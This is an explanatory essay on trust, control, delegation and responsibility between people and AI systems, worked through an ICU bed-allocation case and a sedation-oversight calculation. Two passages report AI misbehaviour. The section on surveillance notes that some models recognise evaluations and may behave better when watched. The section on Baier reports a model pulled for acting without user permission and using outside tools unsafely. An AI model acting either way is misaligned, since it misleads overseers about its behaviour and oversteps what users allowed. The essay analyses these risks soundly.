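# Trust, control and moral decision-making between humans and AI collaborators

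## How people and AI systems share a decision

In human–AI decision-making, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system work together on a single decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked suspicious regions, a judge weighs a computed risk score before granting parole, or an office worker lets an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks) book a trip. Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers study whether the person trusts the system, who controls the outcome, who made the moral choice (where there is one), and whether the person stayed autonomous. These questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as one and assume that a trusted system with an off switch leaves the human in charge of everything that matters.

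### The last intensive-care bed

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. The doctor who runs the unit has an AI system that uses medical records to estimate each patient's chance of survival. Patient A's estimated chance is 80% with the bed and 40% without it. Patient B's is 40% with the bed and 10% without it. Patient B has waited longer.

The case and its numbers are fictional, but real intensive care units do run short of beds. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, an analysis of ethical guidance for intensive care, cites studies in which units turned away up to 51% of referred patients. *Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit* (Scully, Goldberg and Sade, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which two cancer patients with nearly equal medical claims need the same bed. Scully argues for a frail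 70-year-old woman whose son, a surgeon, has cleared his week to be with her. Goldberg argues for a 55-year-old man with little English and little money, because a delay would be harder on him. Sade allows that the unit's director might toss a coin. Scully also mentions an objection from Valera and colleagues, who hold that doctors should assess each patient on his or her own merits and not treat the last bed as a dilemma. That may be good advice about admissions, but it doesn't settle who gets the bed when both patients merit one.

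The doctor and the system could share this decision in at least three ways. In the *advisory arrangement*, the system reports its estimates or ranks the patients, and the doctor decides. In the *rule arrangement*, the doctor sets the criterion beforehand, such as giving the bed to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise most, and the system applies it. In the *override arrangement*, the system allocates the bed, and the doctor may reverse the allocation.

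Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish such arrangements by asking what happens if the human does nothing. If an emergency calls the doctor away under the advisory arrangement, the bed stays empty until she returns. Baum and Laux call her a "gate" because the process yields no decision without her contribution. Under the override arrangement, the system's choice takes effect in her absence. They call her a "switch" in this case because she can redirect a process that runs without her. The rule arrangement also runs without her, but she has shaped its results in advance. Baum and Laux count this as continuing human involvement only if someone can inspect how the rule works in practice and revise it; otherwise, the rule is part of the system's design.

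Present practice is closest to the advisory arrangement, and the override arrangement is still mostly hypothetical for allocating beds. Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, found that most AI devices on the market for these units support diagnosis, while others predict complications. Some tools work across many patients at once. The paper gives the example of a system that ranks everyone in the unit by risk of deterioration over the next six hours, so that staff know whom to see first. None of the devices it lists allocates beds. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of 34 systematic reviews, concludes that the evidence does not yet support letting such tools routinely determine triage, the sorting of patients by priority.

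### Advice, reliance, delegation and oversight

*Advice* is an output that leaves the decision with the person who receives it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) call seeking advice "consultation", in which the user takes information or suggestions from the system but makes the final decision.

*Reliance* is acting on the expectation that a person or system will perform, whatever one feels about them. If the doctor gives patient A the bed because the system ranked A first, she relies on the system, even if she dislikes it. Researchers commonly treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) follows this usage, with reliance showing in whether people accept or reject a given piece of advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust more specifically, as a willingness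 to be vulnerable to another party. (Trust also has a strict sense, confidence in the other party alone, and a broad sense that counts the surrounding safeguards too.)

*Delegation* means handing another party a task, the authority to decide it, or both. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, argue that delegation is a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Many of the people they surveyed were happy for an AI agent to do much of the work so long as a human stayed involved or made the final decision. In the hospital, the doctor could let the system gather test results, compute the estimates and alert the ward, and still choose the patient herself. Under the rule arrangement, she delegates more, because the system also applies the criterion she picked. Under the override arrangement, she delegates the choice itself but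 can take it back.

How useful those terms are depends on timing. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as work, and they want stricter limits on tasks whose effects are hard to undo. Once patient A is on a ventilator in the last bed, the doctor cannot easily move A out, so a right to override is much less useful then than it was ten minutes earlier.

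Biswas and colleagues use "delegation" differently, measuring it as a choice between accepting the AI's output and acting independently. By the definitions above, that choice is reliance, and it is delegation only if the person also gives up the authority to decide.

*Control* means checking how a task is going and being able to intervene. *Oversight* is control that someone exercises deliberately, as an assigned job, to reduce a system's risks. This follows the working definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), who judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely or less severe. In their account, an overseer must understand enough to recognise when something is wrong and have the power to act on it.

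Being a necessary step in a process is therefore not enough to make someone an overseer. Baum and Laux would not use that word for a doctor who signs every ranking without reading it. A colleague who reviews a month of bed allocations and can have the system changed may be a better overseer, even if she never decides an individual case. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A doctor who has thirty seconds to veto an allocation and cannot see the reasons for it would be in roughly that position. Philosophers use the term *meaningful human control* for control that keeps a system responsive to human moral reasons and keeps some human answerable for it.

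### Moral decisions and technical decisions

A decision is a moral one when other people's interests are at stake and whoever makes it owes them reasons. Allocating the bed meets both conditions. One patient may die as a result, and her family can fairly ask why. "The system ranked her second" would not answer them, because it identifies the source of the ranking but doesn't explain why her claim weighed less.

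Estimating a patient's chance of survival is a technical decision with moral effects. A bad estimate may kill someone, but evidence can show that it was bad. If the system assigns a 40% chance of survival to a large group of patients and only 15% of them live, something is wrong with the system. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) similarly distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, an AI system that analyses emergency calls for patterns of breathing and speech associated with heart attacks. Lives depend on its output, but the human operator still makes the decision. They compare it with a therapy dog in a care home, which needs safety training but which nobody expects to reason about ethics.

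Even perfect survival estimates for patients A and B would leave open the moral question of who should get the bed. If A gets it, the expected number of survivors is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If B gets it, the number is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A rule of saving the most lives therefore favours A. A rule of helping the worst-off first favours B, who has only a 10% chance without the bed. First come, first served also favours B, and a coin toss favours neither. People can agree on every estimate and still disagree about which rule to use. *How to allocate intensive care resources during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that, in triage generally, severity scores and outcome predictions rest on biological measurements, which cannot resolve an ethical dilemma.

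The two kinds of decision are not fully separate. Someone had to choose what the system predicts, and survival to discharge, years of life gained and quality of life afterwards could each produce a different ranking. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a comparison of AI and human choices in medical allocation, cites earlier work arguing that medical AI carries human and institutional judgements through its data, design and use. The doctor in the advisory arrangement may therefore receive a number that reflects a moral view. I don't think this removes the distinction, but it means that someone else may already have made a moral choice that the doctor appears to make.

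The difference also affects what it means to rely on a system well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines *appropriate reliance* as correct reliance on AI advice. What counts as correct is fairly clear for a survival estimate, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. A researcher can fault the doctor for following a bad forecast, but faulting her for following a ranking that puts the worst-off first would mean taking a side in the moral dispute.

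A system's moral judgements do not reliably indicate how it would allocate resources. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, identify moral responsibility about as accurately as people do, but do not act on those judgements when they allocate scarce medical resources. A doctor who vetted such a model by asking it to judge each patient's conduct could therefore be badly wrong about which patient it would give a hospital bed.

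### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose that, under the override arrangement, the system gives patient A the bed, the doctor lets the allocation stand, and patient B dies. The question of who is responsible is ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) both adapt his list to AI.

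One sense is *causing the outcome*. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be a cause, not the only cause or the most important one. The system's allocation counts as a cause, and so, arguably, does the doctor's failure to reverse it. The shortage of beds also counts, because events and circumstances can be causes too.

Another is *having the duty to attend to the outcome*, which exists before anything has gone wrong. The doctor has this duty because of her job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci extend it to the people who design and control such systems, who ought to make sure that the systems do not damage other people's rights and interests. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but not moral duties, because it is not a voluntary actor and cannot choose to act differently.

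Then there is *having to explain the outcome*. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because the software behind it is opaque to her. The doctor in the bed example may owe patient B's family an explanation and find herself in the same difficulty. *Deserving blame* is a further matter, because it depends on what she intended, knew or could control. If the estimate for patient B was wrong in a way that no competent doctor could have noticed, she has a good excuse, and she still owes the family an explanation. (Legal liability is separate again: a court may order a hospital to pay compensation without finding that anyone deserved moral blame.)

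Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, places moral responsibility with the people who delegate and design, never with the machine. This doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the doctor, the hospital and the developer. Ordinary opinion also doesn't fully match Radanliev's view. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, participants assigned tasks and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned causal responsibility and blame to both to a similar degree. A survey can provide evidence about whom people blame, but it can't establish whether a machine can deserve blame.

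### Four questions with different answers

With these terms in hand, it is easier to see how trust, control, moral choice and autonomy separate.

How much a person trusts an AI system does not tell us how much control they have kept over a decision. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports that people may verify a system they trust when a task is risky or personally meaningful, and delegate to one they trust less when they are tired or lack expertise. For example, a doctor may trust a system and still check it carefully because a life depends on the result. She may also distrust it and follow it anyway at four in the morning because she has no time to check.

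Controlling a decision is also different from making the moral choice behind it. Under the rule arrangement, the doctor might choose the criterion on Monday and be asleep when the system applies it on Thursday night, so she makes the moral choice but has no control over that allocation as it happens. Under the override arrangement, she can stop the allocation, but a development team she has never met chose the criterion. If she lets every allocation stand, she may be carrying out a moral choice without knowing that anyone made one.

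*Human autonomy* is a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are their own. *System autonomy* is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. More of one need not mean less of the other. A system that applies a doctor's considered rule all night runs without her and still carries out her values. Baum and Laux describe a contrasting case, in which a clinician supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and can override it. Long use has changed her sense of which patients are in danger, and the change persists even when she overrides the system. She has control, but her judgement is no longer fully independent of the system she is supposed to check. It is harder to say whether she has also lost autonomy, since textbooks and senior colleagues shape a doctor's judgement too.

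The patients' autonomy is at stake as well as the doctor's. Part of Scully's argument for the 70-year-old woman is that a postponement would take away her control over her own plans, including having her son at the bedside. All three arrangements could preserve the doctor's autonomy while giving patients A and B no say.

### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument can separate these questions, but finding out what people do takes observation, and each method leaves something out. Experiments can isolate causes, but only under artificial conditions. Biswas and colleagues gave 240 participants scripted AI outputs with fixed levels of accuracy, and Chiatti and colleagues had 56 participants, mostly computer science students, judge AI answers about short videos. The second study measured only what participants said they would delegate in a similar future task. Surveys reach a wider range of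 people and situations. Wheeler and colleagues' survey covered 289 US adults and 45 scenarios, but surveys like this record preferences about imagined cases. Small close-up studies show how a choice unfolds. For *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 computer science undergraduates each spent about 45 minutes with an AI agent that could send emails and execute commands, though a sample of that size cannot show how common any reaction is. Records of real use avoid the artificial setting, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of conversations with language models, cautions that they show what users say next and leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

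## How trust and control relate

Many people assume that trust and control exclude each other. On this view, a doctor who checks every output of an AI system doesn't trust it. In *The Trust/Control Duality*, Möllering (2005) finds this assumption both in the saying "trust is good, control is better" and in optimistic management research that presents trust as an alternative to control.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". This definition seems at first to support the common view.

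"Irrespective of" is weaker than "without", though. Under this definition, a doctor can trust a nurse whom the hospital also monitors, provided the doctor would still be willing to depend on the nurse if the monitoring stopped. The definition excludes only willingness that exists because of the monitoring. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he doesn't trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. The employee may seem to trust the colleague, but he takes very little risk.

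They separate trust from predictability for a similar reason. A boss who always punishes staff for bringing him bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make them more willing to bring it. Predictable good behaviour can also have an external cause, such as strict controls, and may stop when those controls are removed.

The definition covers only parties whom the truster sees as acting with volition, so it leaves open whether people can trust an AI system or only rely on it. The problem behind the definition still applies to AI. If a hospital's AI system has an excellent record under close supervision, the record alone doesn't show how much is due to the system and how much to its supervisors.

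### The beliefs that make up trust

The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone studied how trust and control relate with autonomous software in mind. In *Trust and control* (2000), they accept that control excludes trust, but only a narrow kind of trust, which is one component of what a person needs before relying on someone. They restated the argument in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy* (2002).

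In their theory, trust consists of beliefs about an agent, a task and a goal. Suppose the doctor who runs an intensive-care unit is deciding whether to let an AI system adjust a patient's sedative overnight. She may believe that the system can choose suitable doses, which is a belief about its *competence*. She may also believe that it will do so, and won't stall or drift into some other task, which is a belief about its *disposition*. For a human agent, disposition would include willingness. A system can be competent without having the right disposition. For example, it might do very well on test cases and still abandon its instructions six hours into a night with a real patient.

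She also believes that she needs the system, or at least does better with it (the *dependence* belief), and that the patient will be properly sedated because of it (the *fulfilment* belief).

Trust has degrees because each belief can be stronger or weaker, but the doctor must either hand over the dosing or keep it. She delegates when her trust passes a threshold, which depends on the stakes and the alternatives. If she is 85% confident in the system, she might delegate on a night with three emergencies and refuse on a quiet one, without trusting it any more or less. Someone who sees her delegate can therefore tell that her confidence was high enough that night, but not how high it was. This is one reason to expect the gaps between trust and delegation that experimenters have measured.

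Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish trust *in* an agent from trust *that* the goal will be reached. Trust in the dosing system is strict trust, which concerns the system's competence and disposition. Trust that the patient will be properly sedated is broad trust (they call it "global"), which also depends on the nurse, the monitor's alarm and the drug pump. An excellent system attached to a faulty pump deserves high strict trust but low broad trust. With an alert nurse beside it, even a mediocre system may deserve high broad trust despite low strict trust.

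### Control as feedback and intervention

In this theory, control consists of checking, called feedback, and intervention. A doctor who gets hourly reports but can't change anything has only feedback, while one with an off switch and no reports can intervene but has to guess when.

Castelfranchi and Falcone list five forms of intervention. The doctor can *stop* the task and take the patient off automated dosing. She can *substitute* herself for the system and do some or all of the work. She can *correct* the delegation by changing the task, for example by telling the system to wake the patient gradually instead of keeping him asleep. She can *specify* the task more tightly, for example by setting a maximum dose, or make it more abstract and give the system more discretion. She can *repair* the delegation by leaving the task as it is and adding whatever else the goal requires, such as a second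 drug to support the patient's blood pressure.

The list is useful because people often discuss human control of AI as if it meant only the ability to switch the system off. Stopping the system is a poor remedy when the patient still needs sedation and nobody is free to provide it. Specification lets people exercise control before anything has gone wrong.

Management researchers use the word "control" more broadly. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations*, define it as the direction and regulation of behaviour through rules, norms, procedures, incentives and enforcement. A bonus for good work is control under this definition, even if nobody checks the work while it is being done.

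### Four claims about control and trust

With these distinctions, Castelfranchi and Falcone make four claims.

They keep one part of the common view, that control opposes strict trust. A doctor who had complete confidence in the dosing system's competence and disposition would have no reason of her own to check it, so her checking makes up for confidence she lacks. But people also check for reasons unrelated to their own confidence. The hospital may require it, or the doctor may want a record to show the patient's family.

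The next claim is that control completes broad trust. When confidence in the agent alone is too low for the task, safeguards can make up the difference. For example, a doctor who would not leave a patient to an AI system alone may leave the patient to the system and a nurse together. Control in this way makes delegation possible, so checking is not only a symptom of distrust.

Control also requires new trust. The doctor must trust the nurse to look at the monitor, the monitor to show the right figures, and perhaps an authority to step in if the nurse neglects her duties. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that the doctor must also trust the agent as something she can monitor and control. A system might choose good doses but still produce misleading reports about them.

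Even if someone checks the checkers, the doctor still has to trust whoever does that. Möllering generalises this difficulty. He says that positive expectations are based on control when they rest on the social structures that constrain the other party, and on trust when they rest on the other party's assumed benevolence. Structures never remove all of a person's freedom, so anyone who relies on them also assumes that the other party won't misuse the freedom that is left. Conversely, people can only recognise good intentions within some shared set of rules. Möllering concludes that trust and control presuppose each other, though neither reduces to the other, and that accepting the uncertainty that remains takes a leap of faith, which he calls "suspension".

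Möllering's example is a 1999 book negotiation between the German publisher Heiner Lindner and Oskar Lafontaine, who had just resigned as finance minister. The controls, in Möllering's sense, were faxed offers, draft contracts and a shared understanding that bidding ends once the author has chosen a publisher. They could protect Lindner only if Lafontaine kept to them. Lindner later accused Lafontaine of double-crossing him after they had agreed on a deal, which Lafontaine denied. Möllering uses Lindner's published diary to show how a person forms expectations, not as proof of what happened. Lumineau and colleagues object that the idea of a duality between trust and control, though influential, has never been put into measurable form, so it is unclear what observation would count against it. The narrower point that every check relies on something the controller has not checked doesn't depend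 on the rest of the thesis.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also argue, surprisingly, that control can raise strict trust. In their view, control sometimes makes an agent more willing or more effective, which gives the controller good reason to think better of it. A trainee whose supervisor reviews his prescriptions, for example, may take more care and learn faster.

The claim that control opposes strict trust is about why someone chooses to control, so it is compatible with the claim that control can increase strict trust through its effect on the agent. But if the trainee takes care only while the supervisor is looking, his new willingness depends on the monitoring, and strict trust is supposed to be confidence apart from monitoring. Mayer and colleagues would describe him as cooperating under control. The second claim holds where the improvement outlasts the supervision, as it does when the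 trainee has really learned to prescribe. Control can also raise strict trust by producing evidence. A doctor who has checked five hundred doses and found them right knows more about the system, even though her checking did nothing to improve it.

### Influencing control and correcting control

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish two functions of control that relate to trust differently. *Influencing control* acts on the agent and aims to prevent violations or mistakes. A supervisor who says she will read every prescription hopes the trainee will make fewer errors. *Correcting control* acts after a violation or mistake and aims to keep it from causing failure or damage. A pharmacist who intercepts a wrong prescription prevents harm whether or not the trainee knew she would check it.

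A single arrangement can provide both correcting and influencing control. The difference still matters for AI, because correcting control works on any agent whose errors can be seen and repaired in time, while influencing control works only if the agent registers the control and behaves differently because of it.

Control that corrects mistakes is easy to put into numbers. The figures below are invented. They concern sedative doses rather than who gets the last bed, because experts could agree afterwards on whether a dose was right.

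Suppose that the system, left alone, acts well with a probability of 0.90. A nurse oversees it. She detects 70% of its failures and successfully repairs 80% of the ones she detects, so she rescues 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of all failures. The overall success rate becomes

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.56 = 0.956.

If the doctor requires at least 0.95 before she delegates, she will delegate with the nurse present but not otherwise. The nurse's presence raises the doctor's broad trust, while her strict trust in the system stays at 0.90.

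Overseers can also override actions that were good. Suppose the nurse wrongly overrides 5% of the system's good actions, and each wrongful override ends in failure. This lowers the success rate by 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, to 0.911, which removes most of the 0.056 gain from her oversight. The gain falls to zero if she overrides about 6.2% of good actions (0.056 ÷ 0.90), and above that rate patients would do better if she left the system alone.

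In general, if *p* is the system's own success rate, *r* the share of failures that the overseer rescues and *f* the share of good actions that she spoils, the overall success rate is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *pf*.

Oversight helps when (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *pf*. The better the system, the fewer failures there are to rescue and the more good actions there are to spoil. The same nurse can therefore be a large help with a poor system and a hindrance with a very good one:

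| System's own success rate | With an overseer who never wrongly overrides | With an overseer who wrongly overrides 5% of good actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| 0.90 | 0.956 | 0.911 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.946 |

With 5% wrongful overrides, the nurse's interventions lower the overall success rate once the system's own success rate exceeds about 0.918. A hospital that upgraded its system from 0.90 to 0.99 without changing how she oversees it would get better results than before, but worse results than if she never intervened. The hospital would not necessarily be right to remove her, because the calculation counts every failure alike, and a nurse who causes several slightly wrong doses but prevents one fatal overdose is probably worth having. It could instead ask her to intervene only when she is very sure, or only when a mistake would be dangerous.

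Control also requires trust, because the doctor's figure of 0.956 depends partly on her estimate of the nurse's reliability. If the nurse detects 40% of failures instead of 70%, the probability of success is 0.932 with no wrongful overrides and 0.887 with a 5% rate of wrongful overrides. In the second case, the doctor has delegated because of a safeguard that lowers the chance of success, and she may not find out unless someone records the nurse's decisions as well as the system's.

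### Whether surveillance makes a partner less trustworthy

People also react to oversight itself, and Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that control can make an agent less reliable as well as more. A person may feel insulted by supervision or become too anxious to work well, in which case removing surveillance could make them more trustworthy. Lumineau and colleagues describe a mechanism from earlier management theory in which some controls signal bad intentions and weaken a person's own motivation to cooperate.

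Even a small effect can matter. Suppose a junior doctor replaces the dosing system, and the nurse's supervision lowers his own success rate from 0.90 to 0.85. If the nurse rescues 56% of his failures and spoils 5% of his good actions, the overall success rate is about 0.89, slightly below what he would have achieved alone.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Adverse effects of control?*, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid jobs, and introduced a control mechanism after the working relationship had begun. Performance fell significantly. The drop came mainly on challenging tasks and mainly from workers who had motives other than money, while performance on simple tasks did not change. This pattern is unwelcome for anyone supervising skilled work, because the difficult tasks are often the valuable ones and employers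 presumably want to keep people who care about the work for its own sake.

*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little evidence of such costs. The workers did return good treatment, but they worked hardest when their rewards depended on what they did. A conditional reward is control in the broad sense that Lumineau and colleagues use, but it need not carry the same message as a new check on someone who has been working without one, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Herz and Zihlmann also found no harm from control on simple tasks, so the kind of work may explain part of the difference.

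Together, the studies fit Castelfranchi and Falcone's view that control can raise or lower trust, depending on the circumstances. But this view predicts little until someone specifies when control does each. For people, two plausible factors are the difficulty of the task and the worker's motives.

Falcone and Castelfranchi meant their account to apply to autonomous systems, so in principle it allows that giving up surveillance of an AI system could make it more trustworthy. But a system could respond to this show of trust only if it could tell whether anyone was checking it. By 2026 developers and outside researchers had evidence that some AI models can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

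A system that can recognise an evaluation meets one condition for influencing control, because it can register that someone is checking. It may then behave better when observed than it does otherwise. If so, the checks improve its behaviour while they last, but the resulting record overstates how well it behaves at other times. A doctor who based her strict trust on that record would set it too high. To learn how the system behaves unobserved, she needs evidence from occasions that the system cannot tell apart from ordinary use.

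None of this shows that such a system would improve if people stopped checking it. People who behave better when trusted do so because they value the other party's good opinion or feel they owe something in return. An AI system could detect a test without having either motive. Until there is evidence that AI systems have similar motives, the case for relaxing surveillance of them needs other grounds, such as a long record of good performance or the harm caused by wrongful overrides.

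### Trust and contracts between organisations

Researchers who study firms have argued for decades about whether trust and control are substitutes or complements. Control in these studies usually means a formal contract. If the two are substitutes, a firm that trusts its partner gains less from a detailed contract. If they are complements, each makes the other more valuable.

The dispute is hard to follow because it mixes two questions. One is whether trust and contracts tend to occur together. The other is whether having more of one changes the benefit of the other. In a simple statistical model, a client's satisfaction might be

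*a* + *b* × contract + *c* × trust + *d* × contract × trust.

Trust and contracts are complements if *d* is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Neither result shows whether firms with detailed contracts also have high trust, because firms could consistently build up both and still gain less from the contract as trust grew.

Much of the evidence suggests that contracts and trust complement each other. *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?*, a study of firms that buy information services, found that managers combine more customised contracts with closer, trust-based relationships ("relational governance"). In *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance*, Cao and Lumineau (2015) pooled 149 empirical studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. Contracts were positively correlated with trust and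 shared norms, and all three jointly improved satisfaction and performance and reduced opportunism. A correlation across so many relationships is good evidence that contracts don't generally drive out trust, but weaker evidence that they create it, since partners who already trust each other may find it easier to negotiate a thorough contract.

Rai, Keil and colleagues (2012), in *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing*, found the opposite interaction in 335 ventures where one company paid another to run part of its business. Contracts and relationships both helped to explain client satisfaction, relationships more so, but elements of the two acted as substitutes. Cao and Lumineau offer some reasons why studies disagree. In their data, the link between contracts and relationships varied with the institutional environment, the type and length of the relationship,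 and how researchers measured contracts. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the measurements.

Uncertainty also affects how well contracts and trust work. Krishnan, Geyskens and Steenkamp, in *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances*, combined 82 samples covering more than 15,000 alliances. Contracts worked best when uncertainty about the partner's behaviour was low to moderate and uncertainty about the surrounding environment was moderate to high. When both kinds of uncertainty were high, contracts harmed performance. Trust also works less well under those conditions, so adding it is not a simple remedy, and the firms might do better to bring the work in-house.

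Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinctions help explain how trust and control could be both substitutes and complements. Correcting control is a substitute for strict trust in the statistical sense, because it contributes less the more the system deserves strict trust. In the dosing example, the nurse adds 0.194 to the success rate of a system that is right 60% of the time, but only 0.011 to that of a system that is right 90% of the time. Influencing control can be a complement because it may improve the agent itself. Any control that produces evidence of good performance can also be a complement. Contracts serve several of these functions at once and also coordinate the partners' work, so it isn't surprising that studies of contracts as a whole give mixed results.

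Lumineau and colleagues want researchers to move beyond asking whether trust and control are substitutes or complements. They cite work on alliances in which the same mechanisms acted as complements at one stage of a relationship and substitutes at another. They also describe a case study of Magnum Photos, a cooperative owned by its photographers, which has lasted for more than 75 years. Magnum screens new members for shared values, defines their copyrights clearly and limits their autonomy. According to the study, these substantial controls create trust, partly because members interpret one another's behaviour consistently. People who don't share the values may find the same controls excessive and exclusionary, so a single arrangement can build trust among some of the people it affects and reduce it among others.

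These findings concern relations between people and between firms, so they apply only partly to AI. They apply most directly to the relationship between a hospital and the company that supplies its AI system. Both parties can make promises and face consequences for breaking them, and a contract might require the supplier to report faults or allow the hospital to audit the software. The doctor has no such contract with the system itself. She controls it through feedback and intervention, and a penalty clause would not make the system choose doses more carefully.

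Technology can also introduce control that nobody planned. Another study that Lumineau and colleagues summarise followed an organisation as it deployed new technology. Staff found that they could incidentally monitor one another's work habits, and the organisation could covertly evaluate how people used the technology. Some employees responded by concealing their use or resisting together, and suspicion could then turn into distrust. An AI system on a hospital ward could have a similar effect if it logged every override. The logs would help the hospital find out whether the nurse's interventions do any good, which the doctor needs to know. They would also let managers watch the nurse, who might then override less often for reasons unrelated to the patient.

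## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

A doctor can expect good results from a closely supervised AI system without having much confidence in the system itself. Many philosophers doubt that even well-founded confidence in a machine could amount to trust. In their view, the doctor can trust only someone who could betray her, so she can only rely on the system, as she relies on a shelf or a clock.

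### Betrayal and disappointment

Much of the modern debate starts from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means relying on their goodwill. Suppose somebody has poisoned food in the local shop. Customers may have to keep buying food there, and may count on newly hired guards to scare off poisoners. They still rely on other shoppers to leave the food alone, but they no longer trust them, because they are relying on the shoppers' fear of the guards instead of their goodwill.

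Failed reliance and broken trust also call for different reactions. Baier says that Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could use his regular habits as a clock, might be disappointed if he slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. Katherine Hawley gives a similar example, which Donati (2024) quotes in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*. If Hawley trusts a friend with a precious vase and the friend carelessly breaks it, she may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under the vase, she may be upset, but demanding an apology from the shelf would make no sense.

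This test concerns the appropriate reaction, which may differ from people's actual reaction. For example, people get angry at printers, but that doesn't make a printer something they could trust in Baier's sense.

Baier adds that trust usually has limits. One person trusts another *with* something she values and gives him some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well, because nobody left that decision to him. An AI agent can similarly overstep without ill will. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI cancelled the model's release in 2026 partly because it could continue a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this was unsafe.

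### What trust adds to reliance

Goodwill is the best-known candidate for what turns reliance into trust, but some ordinary cases of trust don't seem to involve it. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, recounts Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism while expecting no goodwill from her. If trust does require goodwill, an AI collaborator can be trusted only if it cares about the person using it. A friendly tone is poor evidence that it does, since developers can train a system to sound friendly whether or not it cares.

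In Karen Jones's account, trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to come through. A simple dosing program fails this condition because it computes the same dose whether or not anyone depends on it. A language model is a harder case, because its output can change when a user writes that a patient's life depends on the answer. But that change alone doesn't show whether the model takes the patient's need as a reason or just produces different text from different input.

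For Hawley, to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to fulfil it. This account fits O'Neill's example of a doctor, who has professional commitments whether or not she likes the patient. An AI agent can write that it will check the figures before noon, but on Hawley's account it has made a commitment only if it can owe somebody the check. The company that sells the agent can make commitments, and a hospital can hold the company to them.

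Nguyen's own account requires much less of whatever a person trusts. On this account, to trust something is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. People trust the ground this way until an earthquake, and climbers come to trust a rope this way after so many practice falls that falling bores them. A climber who worries about the rope at every move relies on it without trusting it. When the rope or the ground fails, the person feels something sharper than disappointment because she had made it part of how she acts. Nguyen compares this to discovering that one's memory is failing, which can feel like a betrayal even though no promise was broken.

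People can clearly trust AI systems in Nguyen's sense, which is to take an unquestioning attitude towards them. Kant's neighbours could also have trusted him in this sense, if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear. Nguyen treats this attitude as one form of trust among several, so the account does not directly conflict with Baier's.

For anyone who oversees an AI system, though, unquestioning trust is a hazard. A nurse whose job is to question the system's doses can't do so without thinking about whether the system is reliable. In a 2021 essay for the New Statesman, Nguyen describes unquestioning trust as opening unprotected pipelines into a person's mind, which makes it both very efficient and dangerous. This attitude comes in degrees, so someone can have it and still audit the system occasionally. Philosophers still debate how much monitoring is compatible with genuine trust,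 according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

### Trusting AI as a category mistake

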